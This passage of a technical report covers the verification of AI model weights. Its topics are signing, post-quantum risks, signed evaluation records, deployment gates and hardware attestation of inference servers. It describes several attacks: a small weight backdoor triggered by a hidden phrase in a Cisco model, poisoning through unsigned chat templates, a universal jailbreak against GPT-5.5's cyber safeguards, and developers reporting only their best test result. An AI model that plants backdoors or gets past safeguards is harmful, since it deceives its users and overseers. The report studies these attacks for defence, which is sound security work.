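NVIDIA is the most prominent user of OMS. According to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, the company has signed all the models it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, a month before version 1.0 came out. It signs just before publishing, so the signature can't reveal a swap between training and signing. One of NVIDIA's examples is Llama 3.1, which Meta trained. NVIDIA's signature on that model is evidence of what NVIDIA published, so a user checking whether the files match Meta's release has to compare them with Meta's copy.

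IBM signs Granite models through Sigstore. In mid-2025 HiddenLayer reported that Google was prototyping signing for Kaggle, its site for sharing models and datasets. Red Hat distributes the model-signing tool as a technology preview, last updated in April 2026 according to PyPI (2026), the main index of Python software. The package listing *model-signing 1.1.1* shows that the October 2025 version of the original tool was still the latest in May 2026.

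Adoption figures are scarce. DepScope's *model-signing*, an entry in a third-party software index, lists 1,584 weekly downloads of the tool in spring 2026. Downloads are a poor measure of use, since automated jobs may download the same package many times and companies that keep an internal copy may not be counted. Still, the number is very small for a tool meant to protect models everywhere, given that Hugging Face alone has more than two million repositories.

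CoSAI's guidance may encourage more developers to sign. CoSAI's governing board approved the document in September 2025, and OASIS Open's *Coalition for Secure AI Releases Two Actionable Frameworks for AI Model Signing* (2025) announced it in November. The guidance recommends OMS and defines three levels of maturity. The lowest requires a developer to sign the finished model, and an ordinary OMS signature reaches only this level. The middle level adds signed links to the models and data the finished model came from. The highest adds detailed claims about the model's development and properties that software can check against a company's rules.

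NIM, NVIDIA's packaged software for running models, automatically compares checksums of the files it downloads, but leaves the user to verify the signature. The user has to find the model's profile, look up the matching catalogue version, and download the model, signature and certificate before running the check. The check covers this new download, and only NIM's checksums connect that download to the copy NIM runs.

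Sigstore's *Trusting AI Models in Kubernetes* introduces an add-on that checks signatures before a program starts. According to Kliukovkin, the add-on acts only on programs that an administrator has labelled for it, and it checks files already in place with no information about how they got there. If the administrator forgets the label, the program starts without a check. Kliukovkin proposes having KServe, a widely used system for serving models, check signatures when it downloads the files. The proposal was still under review in July 2026.

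Kliukovkin's measurements suggest that speed is not a good reason to skip the check. Hashing a model during the download added less than 0.1% to delivery time, while hashing it in a separate pass afterwards added up to 53%. A 140 GB test artifact, the same size as Heron, took 40.7 minutes to download from object storage, so hashing it during the download would add less than three seconds.

### What a valid signature leaves open

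Halden could put a valid signature on a checkpoint that nobody had tested or that had failed its tests. CoSAI acknowledges that signing does not guarantee a model's performance, fairness or robustness, and tells developers to test their models as well. In arguing for signing, Google assumes that the training infrastructure is trustworthy, which is a large assumption if the concern is an insider.

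Attackers can also exploit files missing from the signed list, such as chat templates. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) notes that signing the entire release and verifying it at inference time would stop such an attack, but that open model hubs rarely work this way.

A harmful change to a model can be very small. Das (2026), a security researcher, added a backdoor to a Cisco security model with 8 billion weights by inserting 136 KB of new weights between two of its layers. The addition was less than 0.001% of the model's size at 16 bits, and the backdoor became active only when a hidden phrase appeared. Das reported the backdoor to Cisco, which uses the model in its security products.

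Das says the altered model passes byte-for-byte hash comparison and every provenance check now in use, but adding weights changes the digest of a complete model. The comparison can succeed if it covers only the original files, or if the signer hashed the model after the change. A strict check against Cisco's own full manifest would expose weights added after signing. A backdoor added before signing is more troubling, because the altered model would then carry Cisco's valid signature. Das recommends scanning the weights as well as checking the signature, but concedes that the scanner also has limits.

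Signatures are also less useful when the people who run a model get it from somebody other than its developer. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* examines 198 of the most-downloaded repositories of GGUF models, most of which are quantised copies. None recorded enough about the conversion for an outsider to repeat it exactly. In a smaller trial, the paper reproduced seven of eight quantised files, but only after working out settings the publishers had left out. A signature on such a copy identifies whoever converted it, but doesn't show that it came from the original weights.

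A valid signature also does not show what a server is running now. Even if Halden's deployment software verifies Heron's signature on every server, this shows only that the right files were on disk at the time of the check.

### If the signature algorithm breaks

Everything above assumes that nobody can produce Halden's signature without its private key. According to Trail of Bits, most of Sigstore relies on one signature algorithm, ECDSA with the P-256 curve. The private key is a very large number, d. The public key is Q = dG, where G is a fixed point on the curve and dG is the sum of d copies of G. A computer can calculate Q from d almost instantly, but finding d from Q takes about 2^128 steps with the best published method on an ordinary computer. Someone with a large enough quantum computer or a mathematical shortcut could find d quickly and sign as Halden without touching its systems,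 even if Halden kept the key in a hardware module.

That possibility became more pressing this month. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics underlying "some of the cryptography that protects the internet". The statement doesn't name an algorithm or describe any methods. The companies don't consider the weaknesses an immediate threat to the public, and they report that the post-quantum standards from NIST, the US standards agency, which are designed to withstand quantum computers, are unaffected. Both companies now plan to move their own systems to those standards in the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now. On 2 December, in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), eight companies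 including Google and Microsoft had backed the US government's call for a faster switch.

Outsiders can't tell whether ECDSA is among the affected algorithms. But anyone who signs models should plan for the possibility, because the recommended remedy is to adopt NIST standards that replace today's public-key cryptography, including ECDSA. SHA-256 is probably safe, because the companies say the standards are unaffected, and one of them builds its signatures from hash functions, with SHA-256 as an option.

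A break would also cast doubt on old signatures. If someone learned to forge ECDSA signatures in 2030, they could sign a fake Heron and date it 2026, and nobody could tell it from the real one by the signature alone. A trustworthy log could be used to tell them apart, because only the genuine signature would have an entry from 2026.

Sigstore's developers therefore want to protect the log early. Hayden-IO, a contributor, considers an attacker who recovers the key behind one model signature, the key behind a login token, or Fulcio's own key. In each case the forged signature would still have to appear in the Rekor log, where people could discover it. This works only if the attacker can't also forge Rekor's checkpoints, so Hayden-IO proposes signing them with both a conventional algorithm and ML-DSA, a NIST post-quantum standard. TrustFabric, a team that builds software for transparency logs,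 has already added ML-DSA to that software and to its system for witnesses.

The certificates also need protection. *Quantum Proofing Sigstore* (Conner, 2026) compares three designs that developers have built as demonstrations. The first adds a post-quantum signature to the log's records, the second adds one to every certificate, and the third groups many certificates into a Merkle tree and signs only the root. A post-quantum signature from a common version of ML-DSA takes up 3,309 bytes, compared with about 72 for ECDSA.

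| Design | Certificate protected | Log protected | Bundle size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sigstore today | No | No | 6.5 KB |
| Extra signature in the log | No | Yes | 16.9 KB |
| Extra signature in each certificate | Yes | If combined with the log design | 43.6 KB |
| Certificates in a Merkle tree | Yes | If combined with the log design | 15.1 KB |

Even the largest bundle is tiny compared with Heron's 140 GB, but size is a problem for Sigstore because its public log also stores entries for huge numbers of small software packages. The Merkle tree design keeps certificates small, but all users would have to update their software, and signers would have to wait for a group to fill. With any of the designs, the signer must also switch to a post-quantum key to protect the signature on the model itself.

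Sigstore hasn't finished adding post-quantum signatures. Its progress report for early 2026 (Sigstore, 2026) mentions a proposed timeline, but Conner still listed the timeline as an open question in May. Blauzvern's *Simplicity through Transparency* presents a design that relies more heavily on the transparency log and reduces what users need for verification to a signed checkpoint.

OMS is further behind in adopting post-quantum signatures. The tool's release notes up to version 1.1.1 list no post-quantum algorithm, and Red Hat's documentation still requires hardware modules to hold keys for NIST elliptic curves such as P-256. Trail of Bits has implemented ML-DSA in Go, but the OMS tool is written in Python and uses Sigstore's Python library. The file list doesn't depend on the signature algorithm, though, so developers could sign the same manifest with a new algorithm.

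Developers shouldn't rush to drop conventional signature algorithms, because post-quantum ones have been studied for less time. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described an attack, found with an AI model, that significantly weakens HAWK, a candidate post-quantum signature scheme. No production system was using HAWK. A developer who requires both a conventional and a post-quantum signature is safe as long as either algorithm remains secure.

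Halden doesn't have to wait for OMS to do this. It could sign Heron's manifest a second time with separate ML-DSA software and publish both signatures, though users would need to know to check the second one. It should also make sure the outside evaluator keeps its own record of Heron's digest. Comparing a file with that record involves no signature, so it would still work if ECDSA failed.

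## Recording which artifact each evaluation used

A signature on Heron's manifest identifies a set of files. Someone who reads Halden's safety report also needs to know whether Halden tested those files, but such reports usually give only the model's name.

### Names and fingerprints

Ristea and Mavroudis measured how much can change while a model's name stays the same by studying system_fingerprint, a short code that OpenAI's API returned with each response. According to OpenAI's documentation, the code identifies the backend configuration that served the request, and developers should treat a new value as a sign that something has changed.

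Between 11 March and 10 May 2026, they collected 69,600 of these codes, 11,600 for each of six model names. Four of the names include a date and are supposed to refer to a fixed version. They sent the requests in batches of 100 from one account, with the same prompt, random seed and settings each time, so any variation had to come from OpenAI's side.

| Model name | Distinct codes | Share of the commonest code |
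|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-2024-05-13 | 37 | 18.8% |
| gpt-4o-2024-11-20 | 77 | 14.8% |
| gpt-4o-2024-08-06 | 129 | 10.2% |
| gpt-4o | 137 | 10.4% |
| gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 | 163 | 8.4% |
| gpt-4.1 | 223 | 7.2% |

A new code shows that the backend changed, but the backend includes serving software and hardware, so these numbers don't show that OpenAI kept changing the weights. OpenAI hasn't published exactly what goes into the code, and much of the variation may come from ordinary differences between servers.

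The codes contain some information about the model. Plain "gpt-4o" shared 121 codes with the August 2024 version and none with the other two dated versions, which fits OpenAI's documentation that the plain name pointed to the August version. Somebody who collected enough codes could tell the versions apart. But a single code is a poor reference for an evaluation report, because a reader who got a different one couldn't tell whether the weights had changed or only the server. OpenAI has now deprecated the field, and its newer API doesn't return it.

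Ristea and Mavroudis call the missing property referential stability, and define it using a function *r*, called a resolution. It takes an identifier *i*, such as "Heron", and returns a system configuration, or the symbol ⊥ if the identifier matches none. The result can depend on the circumstances *c* of the request, such as its date, region or account. The identifier is stable over a set of circumstances *C* if *r*(*i*; *c*) is the same for every *c* in *C*. In these terms, a claim is bound if its identifier is stable over all the circumstances in which people want to use the claim, and doesn't resolve to ⊥.

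Suppose Halden tests Heron in November and wants European customers to rely on the results until March. *C* then covers every European request in those months. If the router sends a few of them to servers with an older system prompt, the claim is unbound, even if every American request reaches the tested configuration. A narrower claim about one week of requests to the evaluator's private API might still be bound.

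Git has identifiers with different degrees of stability. A branch name moves to each new version by design. A tag is meant to stay where it is, but people can move it. A commit hash is computed from the content, so it can't be moved to different content. Most model names behave like branches, and dated names behave like tags. Hosted models have no public equivalent of the commit hash.

Ristea and Mavroudis define an identifier as unstable only if it leads to "materially different" configurations, but they don't explain how to decide which differences are material. A new graphics driver probably isn't material, while a new system prompt may well be. Readers can judge this only if they can see which part of the configuration changed.

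### What developers disclose about the tested version

xAI's disclosure that outsiders tested an early snapshot of Grok 4.20 is far from unusual. miclchen, in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, collected similar statements from system cards, the documents in which developers report a model's tests. (Claude Opus 4.6 did the research and miclchen spot-checked it.) OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 contains several more.

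| Model | Outside tester | What the tester received | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | "An earlier checkpoint", for 7 days | miclchen |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | An early snapshot, 7 days before launch | miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Apollo Research | Two checkpoints, 12 and 10 days before launch | miclchen |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | Two "pre-release checkpoints" | miclchen |
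| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | US and UK government institutes | A "representative launch checkpoint", and one that refused fewer cyber requests | OpenAI |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | Apollo Research | A "representative checkpoint of the final model" | OpenAI |

None of these descriptions identifies the weights. "Representative" is the developer's own judgement, and a reader can't tell whether it means the same weights under another label or a version from two weeks earlier. In one exercise, the US institute's cyber testers used both of their versions, switching to the less restricted one when the launch version refused, so the finding can't be attributed to either version alone.

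Giving testers an early version leaves developers time to fix what the testers find. But longer testing can widen the gap between the tested version and the released one. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, as miclchen quotes it, considers at least 20 business days appropriate for most evaluations. A developer that kept training during those four weeks would release a newer version than the one tested. Letting the tester rerun a short set of tests on the final weights would be sensible, as would publishing the digests of both versions so that readers know they differ.

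An evaluation can also use the right weights with the wrong configuration. In six hours of expert work, the UK institute found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that got past the cyber safeguards on every malicious request OpenAI supplied. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but the institute couldn't check the final ones because of "a configuration issue in the version provided". OpenAI reports that the launch configuration blocked every verified high-severity cyber jailbreak from its other external tests. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) objects that this leaves the public relying on OpenAI's word. A digest of the weights wouldn't have revealed the configuration issue, but comparing a digest of the safeguard settings at the start of testing might have exposed it in time to fix it.

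Some products differ from the tested one only in their settings. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) treats most safety results for GPT-5.5 as "strong proxies" for GPT-5.5 Pro, which uses the same underlying model but runs more computation in parallel for each answer. OpenAI tested Pro separately where it thought the setting could matter. *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals* reports finding no public safety results for the earlier GPT-5.4 Pro, because the GPT-5.4 system card covered only GPT-5.4 Thinking.

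The settings can vary even within one card. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026), the safety tests use the lowest reasoning setting, because most users get that one, and the capability tests use the highest, to find the upper limit. Both choices are reasonable, but the safety and capability scores then reflect different amounts of reasoning. OpenAI also ran the disallowed-content tests without the filters that surround the model in production.

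Evaluators have had trouble working out which model answered a given question, partly because Claude Code could fall back from Claude Fable 5 to Claude Opus 4.8. According to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, the program recorded the switch in a separate log event, so evaluators had to search the logs to find which answers came from Fable. Through the API, a flagged prompt produced a refusal unless the evaluator had turned on the fallback. Some evaluators tried to measure Fable alone and others measured the whole service, so two honestly reported scores for "Claude Fable 5" could describe different things.

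Scores also change after publication. OpenAI published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 3 September and revised Astra's results on HealthBench, a medical test, on 22 September because it had misconfigured the earlier run. The card also warns that its comparison scores for older models may come from later versions of those models. Earlier, in December 2024, outsiders noticed that OpenAI's o1 scored worse than its preview on some tests. An OpenAI employee explained that some of the benchmarks "were not run on the release version", as thezvi recounts in *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*.

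### The missing record

Halden could prevent most of this confusion by attaching a short, signed record to each evaluation. Here is one for a test that Tarn, an imaginary outside evaluator, ran on Heron's 8-bit copy. The digests are shortened and all the values are invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Artifact digest | 7c1e…a94b: root hash of the full manifest, SHA-256, one digest per file |
| Derived from | 52f0…08d3: 16-bit checkpoint, step 48,200; conversion record attached |
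| Served configuration | System prompt: none. Adapters: none. Input and output filters: off. Temperature: 1.0. Reasoning: highest setting. Fallback model: none. Serving software: e6b2…771c |
| Evaluation code | 19ad…c350, including the grading instructions |
| Evaluation data | b807…4f2e: salted digest of 1,200 private requests |
| Date | 9 to 13 November 2026 |
| Evaluator | Tarn, through a private API, without access to the files |
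| Result | Heron refused 1,164 of 1,200 harmful requests (97%); digest of all transcripts: 3d95…e016 |
| Signed by Halden | Artifact, derivation and served configuration |
| Signed by Tarn | Evaluation code and data, date, access and result, plus the digest of Halden's part |

The first entry gives the digest of the 8-bit weights that Halden serves and the procedure used to hash them. If Tarn had tested the 16-bit weights, the record should give the digest of those weights, so that readers could decide how far the result applies to the 8-bit copy.

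The configuration has an entry for each part instead of one digest for everything. Like system_fingerprint, a single digest would change with every software update, and readers would soon learn to ignore it. With separate entries, someone who compares this record with the launched Heron can see that the weights match and that Halden has turned the filters on. If the system prompt is a trade secret, Halden can give its digest instead of the text.

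The digest of the evaluation code would have made OpenAI's HealthBench correction easy to follow, provided that it covered the configuration files. The digest is also useful when a test changes but keeps its name. If another AI model does the grading, the record should identify that model too, since changing the grader can change the score even when Heron stays the same.

Tarn won't want to publish its harmful requests, because Halden or its competitors could train models on them. A digest lets Tarn commit to the set now and show it to an auditor later. Tarn should add a long random value, called a salt, to the set before hashing it. Otherwise, anyone who suspected that Tarn had used a particular list could hash that list and see whether the digests matched.

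Results are better recorded as counts than as a verdict such as "safe" or "passed". The record should also show when an evaluator had access but reached no conclusion. For example, miclchen reports that Apollo gave no formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because it expected the necessary experiments to take a significant amount of time. Without a record, a reader can't distinguish that outcome from a test that nobody attempted.

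The signature is split because Tarn reached Heron only through an API, so it can vouch for what it observed but not for the digest of the weights. A Tarn signature over the whole record would suggest that it vouched for both. Halden therefore signs the part that describes what it served. Tarn's signature includes the digest of Halden's part, so Halden can't later attach the same result to a different model without anyone noticing.

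Halden could still lie in its own half by serving one set of weights through the private API and signing the digest of another, and Tarn couldn't tell. Halden could solve this by giving Tarn the files to hash and test itself. If Halden won't hand over the files, Tarn could run the test inside an enclave that reports the digest.

A second weakness is that Halden could commission ten tests and publish only the best result, and every field in the published record would still be accurate. One remedy is to enter the plan for each test in a transparency log before the test starts. The log would then hold ten plans but only one result, and people could ask about the other nine. This works only if evaluators refuse to start without a logged plan, because people checking the log can't see a test that was never entered.

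### Existing formats

Halden could use an existing file format for its evaluation records, the in-toto statement, which OpenSSF model signatures already contain. The statement's subject would be Heron's digest, and its predicate, the body of the claim, would hold the other fields. Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026), in *Attesting LLM Pipelines*, choose in-toto for claims about training because it ties each claim to exact bytes, so nobody can transfer the claim to another file with the same name.

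There is no agreed predicate type for safety evaluations. The in-toto project has one for test results, but it suits ordinary software tests, where the overall result is a pass, a warning or a failure. It has no dedicated place for a refusal rate, a system prompt or the kind of access an evaluator had. Halden could define its own type, but other companies' software wouldn't be able to interpret it.

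SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) provenance is a predicate that names the system that built a file, the settings and the inputs. For Heron, it could record which training job produced step 48,200 and which script made the 8-bit copy, which would fill the "derived from" field well. It doesn't cover how the finished model behaves. The higher SLSA levels also require a build system that outsiders can't interfere with. This is hard for AI, according to *Securing the AI Software Supply Chain* (Chaudhuri, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2024), because training takes a long time, needs specialised hardware that is difficult to isolate, and often runs on software that lets engineers feed new data or code into a job already under way. Chaudhuri and colleagues, who work at Google, were looking into reconstructing the list of inputs from the company's data-access logs.

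An AI bill of materials is a list of a model's components, such as datasets, base models and software packages. The two main formats are CycloneDX and SPDX. CycloneDX can also record performance figures, so it could include Heron's 97% refusal rate. Sharif objects that both formats describe a model's history without cryptographic verification. That is a fair criticism of a list on its own, but Tan and colleagues address it by bundling a CycloneDX file with signatures and scan reports. A more lasting problem is that an evaluation covers a model in a particular configuration on particular dates, and a bill of materials describes only the model. A list with one score per test can't easily show that Heron refused 97% of requests with its filters off and 99% with them on.

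A model registry is a company's database of its models and their versions. MLflow, a widely used open-source registry, numbers each version and can link it to its training run and test scores, which makes it a convenient place to look up evaluation records. Users can also give a version an alias, such as "champion", and deployment software can load whichever version has that alias. But anyone with permission can move the alias to another version. The scores are usually ordinary database entries that an administrator could edit, so the registry should store the signed evaluation records but not be used in place of them.

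Even proposals written for AI barely cover evaluation. Sharif's draft proposal, which expired in October 2026, defines a chain of five signed records, for training data, weights, quantisation, deployment and each answer. None covers evaluation, so a user could trace an answer back to the training data without learning whether anybody had tested the model. Tan and colleagues include an evaluation summary among the claims a release should carry, but they mean minimal checks, such as a quick test that the model works.

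Halden's most practical option is probably to create an in-toto statement for each evaluation, sign it through Sigstore, and store it in the registry next to the model's own signature. SLSA provenance can cover the conversion to 8 bits, and a bill of materials can list what went into the model for customers who ask.

### Gates that read the record

Records are more useful if software blocks any model that lacks them from being deployed. Google has applied this kind of check to ordinary programs for more than a decade. Its system, Binary Authorization for Borg, controls what may run on Borg, the software that manages Google's production servers. According to Chaudhuri and colleagues, Google built it to stop any single insider from putting an unapproved change into production. It also protects against an outsider who takes over an employee's computer.

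The system's policies allow a program to run only if several people have reviewed and approved the code, an approved and hardened build system made the program, and signed metadata identifies all the source code. The configuration of the job that runs the program is similarly protected against changes by one person acting alone. This protection is especially relevant to AI because many of the recent problems with hosted models came from settings rather than weights.

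Google introduced these checks gradually, in levels, and made its build service sign everything by default so that most teams had no extra work. In 2021 it published a version for other companies, which became SLSA. By April 2024 it was extending the method to models by signing a record that ties each model to the service account that trained it. Google could then check every model against the expected keys, so an insider couldn't overwrite the weights without detection. Such a check establishes where a model came from, so a checkpoint from the right training job would pass even if it had failed its safety tests, unless the policy also required evaluation records.

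Tan and colleagues propose a gate that could require them. It sits in front of each trusted environment, such as the training cluster or the production servers, and allows, quarantines or blocks each model. It checks the file format and signatures, scans for dangerous code, and can also use warnings from security tools that monitor the model as it loads. In their worked example, a team downloads an unsigned model from a public site, in a format that can run code when loaded. The gate quarantines the model and records what is missing and how to fix it. If a trial load in an isolated environment then shows suspicious network traffic, the gate blocks the model.

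A gate for Heron could work like this:

1. It hashes the files that Halden is about to deploy and checks the signature on the manifest.
2. It looks for evaluation records with that digest, and rejects any whose signers aren't on Halden's list of accepted evaluators.
3. It compares the configuration in the records with the one about to go live.
4. It checks that every required test is present, recent enough and above the agreed score.
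5. It allows, quarantines or blocks the release, and logs the decision with its reasons.

The third step will cause the most arguments. Halden changes its system prompt and filters far more often than its weights, and if Tarn had to retest the model after every change, testing would hold up every release. But if these changes bypassed the gate, Halden would miss problems like the brevity instruction that lowered Claude Code's score on one evaluation by 3%. A reasonable compromise is to decide in advance how much testing each kind of change needs. New weights or a new adapter would need the full set of tests. A new system prompt would need a short automatic set that runs in an hour or so, while a graphics driver update might need only a check that the answers haven't changed.

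There is no good evidence yet on how well such gates work for AI models. Chaudhuri and colleagues report no figures on attacks stopped or time lost, though Google's use of the system across the company suggests that the burden is tolerable for ordinary software. Tan and colleagues have no results yet, but their planned measurements include the delay per model, the share of attack steps that trigger a rule, the number of harmless models the gate stops and how often people ask for exceptions. The delay probably won't be a serious obstacle, since hashing a model while it downloads adds almost no time. Exceptions may matter more, because the gate offers little protection if people approve them too easily.

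A gate also covers only the machines set up to enforce it. Google owns its servers and the software that manages them, but Halden rents some of its servers from a hosting company. Unless the contract requires the same check and the hosting company's own software enforces it, an administrator there could bypass Halden's gate and load other files.

### What the law asks for

Neither the EU's Code of Practice nor California's SB 53 requires a developer to attach a digest of the tested model to its evaluation results. Illinois's new act adds a duty to protect weights from theft and tampering, but that duty does not cover identifying which weights were tested.

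The EU Code comes closest. Companies can voluntarily follow it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. They use its standard documentation form to provide evidence of a model's authenticity, where available, such as a secure hash if they distribute the model's files or a web address if they offer the model as a service. Halden could therefore enter the address of its API as the evidence for Heron. Even for a downloadable model, the form doesn't connect the hash to any particular evaluation.

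SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to publish a report when they release a new or substantially modified model. Large developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and the part that outside evaluators played. The law doesn't require them to identify the weights that the evaluators tested. Ristea and Mavroudis point out that rules of this kind rest on the assumption that an audit stays informative until the developer declares a change. Outsiders have no independent way to tell whether a developer has changed a hosted model without declaring it.

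Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which the governor signed on 6 July 2026, takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to Nee, in *Addressing emerging AI security requirements in new laws through AI model weights*, it requires large developers to safeguard model weights against theft, tampering and unauthorised access. Signed manifests would be a sensible way to detect tampering, so the act may encourage developers to keep digests internally. But a developer could protect its weights well and still publish test results for an earlier checkpoint.

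Regulators could close much of this gap by adding two lines to reports that developers already have to write, one for the digest of each tested artifact and one for that of the released artifact. A digest reveals nothing useful about secret weights. Published digests would show how often a company changes its model, which some companies would rather keep quiet, but they could file the digests confidentially with the regulator and publish only whether the tested and released digests match.

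## Proving which weights an inference server has loaded

Halden's release gate checks Heron's files before deployment, but it can't show a user what a server has in memory. A digest of the weights sent by the server would be poor evidence, because an administrator at the hosting company could load other weights and program the server to send the expected digest anyway. With hardware attestation, a chip signs a report of what the server has loaded, using a key that the administrator can't reach.

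### From start-up to an encrypted request

Most current systems run the model in a confidential virtual machine. An ordinary virtual machine is a simulated computer on a shared server, and the hosting company's software can read all of its memory. Recent AMD and Intel server processors can encrypt that memory with keys that never leave the chip, which makes the whole virtual machine an enclave. AMD calls this feature SEV-SNP, and Intel calls its version TDX.

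Cohere's *Remote Attestation* explains how customers of Cohere, which develops language models for businesses, can check an encrypted deployment before sending it any data. A similar check for Heron would have seven steps:

1. The manufacturer puts a secret key in each processor and issues a certificate for the matching public key.
2. When the virtual machine starts, the processor hashes its firmware before running it. Each layer then hashes the next one before starting it, from the firmware to the operating system's kernel and on to the serving software.
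3. Software in the enclave creates an encryption key pair and keeps the private key in protected memory.
4. The user's software sends a nonce, a fresh random number.
5. The processor signs a report that contains the measurements, the nonce and the enclave's public key or its digest.
6. The user's software traces the certificates back to AMD or Intel, checks the signature and the nonce, confirms that debugging is off, and compares the measurements with the reference values.
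7. If everything matches, it encrypts the user's request with the enclave's public key.

The second step works because the measurements go into registers that software can add to but can't set directly. Each addition replaces the register's value with H(old value ‖ new digest), where H is a hash function and ‖ means joining the two end to end. If somebody installs a malicious kernel, the firmware adds that kernel's digest to the register before starting it. The kernel can add more digests afterwards, but it would have to break the hash function to get the register back to the expected value.

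The nonce stops the hosting company from saving a good report, starting different software and then sending the saved report. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, a survey from around the end of 2025, describes Trail of Bits' finding that reports from Meta's private AI service for WhatsApp lacked this guarantee of freshness. An attacker who once extracted an enclave's private key could have kept using it with the old report indefinitely. Meta has since fixed the problem.

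Including the public key in the report prevents a different attack. A dishonest host could run one genuine enclave, forward its reports to users, and try to answer their requests from another machine. But the other machine doesn't have the enclave's private key, so it can't decrypt the requests.

On AMD machines, Cohere's customers do the comparison in step six by running the checking software themselves. On Intel machines, a service called Intel Trust Authority checks the report and issues a signed token that is valid for a few minutes. The token is convenient, but customers then depend on Intel to have checked the report properly. Intel also offers evidence that the service was running unmodified code inside its own enclaves.

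A matching measurement shows that the server started the same software that produced the reference value. If Halden publishes reference values but no source code, users can tell when the software changes but not what it does. Pattern Labs (now Irregular) and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) therefore recommends that everyone involved be able to audit the source code and, ideally, compile it into an identical program. Outsiders can rebuild Tinfoil's published virtual machine image byte for byte. A public GitHub workflow calculates the reference values and records them in Sigstore's transparency log.

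### Adding the GPU

Heron's calculations run on eight GPUs, so protecting the main processor isn't enough. NVIDIA's recent data-centre GPUs have secret keys and can produce their own attestation reports. In confidential mode, hardware firewalls block the host from a protected region of the GPU's memory, as Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* (2025) explains. The processor and the GPU also authenticate each other and encrypt data passing between them, according to Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer*.

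The user needs evidence about both the processor and the GPU. Tinfoil's enclave software checks each GPU's report during start-up and aborts if a check fails. Since the processor has already measured that software, a valid report from the processor implies that the GPUs passed. On AMD machines, Cohere's checking software instead gets evidence from both chips and has an NVIDIA service compare the GPU's evidence with NVIDIA's reference values. Each check takes more work, but the user gets fresh evidence about the GPU instead of relying on a test from start-up.

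Some AI chips have no attestation of their own. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest attaching such a chip to the processor's enclave so that only the enclave can use it. They concede that this isn't fully secure, because data travels to the chip unencrypted. They also treat the accelerator as a single device and don't cover the links between several of them, so Halden would have to secure the links between Heron's GPUs as well.

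Even a perfect GPU report wouldn't identify Heron, because it covers the GPU's firmware, driver and security settings, not the weights, which the processor later copies into the GPU's memory as data.

### The weights arrive too late

The processor's report has the same gap. The virtual machine starts from a fairly small image that contains the operating system and serving software, and then reads Heron's 70 gigabytes from a separate disk. A server with the tested Heron and one with a retrained, dangerous Heron could therefore produce the same measurements.

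Pattern Labs and Anthropic want the program in the enclave to be a generic loader that works with many models and rarely needs changing. This makes the program easier to audit, but its measurement identifies only the loader, not the model it loads.

The same problem affects the rules that restrict AI agents. Duddu, Caulfield and He (2026), in *KNOX*, built an attested test environment for agents, in which a new set of rules for each prompt restricts what the agent's tools can do. Intel's report covers the machine at launch, so it can't show whether the software installed those rules. Duddu and colleagues suggest adding the rules to one of the registers while the machine is running. This would close the gap, but they leave it for future work.

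Halden could build Heron into the virtual machine's image so that the start-up measurement covers it. Halden would then need a separate image of 70 gigabytes or more for every model and every software update. Tinfoil considered this but decided to keep one image for the software and attach models separately.

Microsoft's *Confidential Computing* (2024) describes two other ways to attest programs that start later on its Azure cloud. Explicit attestation adds the programs' digests to a register, while implicit attestation relies on the measured system to guarantee the integrity of the disk they load from. Both methods also work for weights.

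### Hashing the weights once

In the simpler, explicit method, the loader hashes the weights as it reads them, and the enclave includes the digest in a signed report. The user trusts the digest because the hardware has already measured the loader that computed it.

*Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* describes a system that works this way. On a server with an NVIDIA H100, the system took between 58 and 65 seconds at start-up to hash each of three models with 7 to 9 billion weights. If those weights were stored at 16 bits, Heron's 8-bit copy would take a little over four minutes at the same speed. The system reuses the digest for every later answer, so it hashes the weights only when a server starts.

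The same system can also sign a statement about an individual answer, covering the digests of the model, the input, the system prompt and the output. Having the hardware sign each statement would be slow, so the enclave creates a signing key, has the hardware attest it once, and then uses it to sign the statements. In one set of tests, hashing and signing added 0.003–0.005% to the running time.

Such a statement repeats the digest from start-up without checking the weights again, so a user has to trust the measured software not to replace them in memory afterwards. If Halden wants to update models without restarting its servers, the loader needs to hash the new weights and issue a new report before serving them.

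If a loader hashes the weight files on disk and then reads them again to load them, an administrator at the hosting company, which owns the disk, could swap the files between the two reads. The loader should therefore copy the weights into protected memory first, then hash that copy and run the model from it.

This method lets Halden choose how the loader computes the digest. If the loader builds the same manifest as the evaluator's software, its root hash will match the one in the evaluation record, and nobody has to translate between two kinds of digest.

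### Checking every read

Tinfoil uses the implicit method. Its Modelwrap software computes a Merkle root for a model, and that root goes into a configuration file. The digest of the file goes into the kernel command line, a short list of settings that the kernel reads when it starts. The processor measures the command line. A change to the weights would therefore change the root, the configuration file and the measurement, even though the server hasn't read any weights when the processor signs its report.

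The kernel enforces the root hash with dm-verity. If a block doesn't match the hash tree, the read fails and the serving software never receives the data. This protects against a host that alters the disk after an initial check. Ordinary serving software needs no changes because the kernel does all the checking. Android phones have used dm-verity since 2013 to detect tampering with their system files.

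Tinfoil measured how long it takes to build the disk images:

| Model | Size | Build time |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M | 549 MB | 5 seconds |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 183 GB | 4 minutes 5 seconds |
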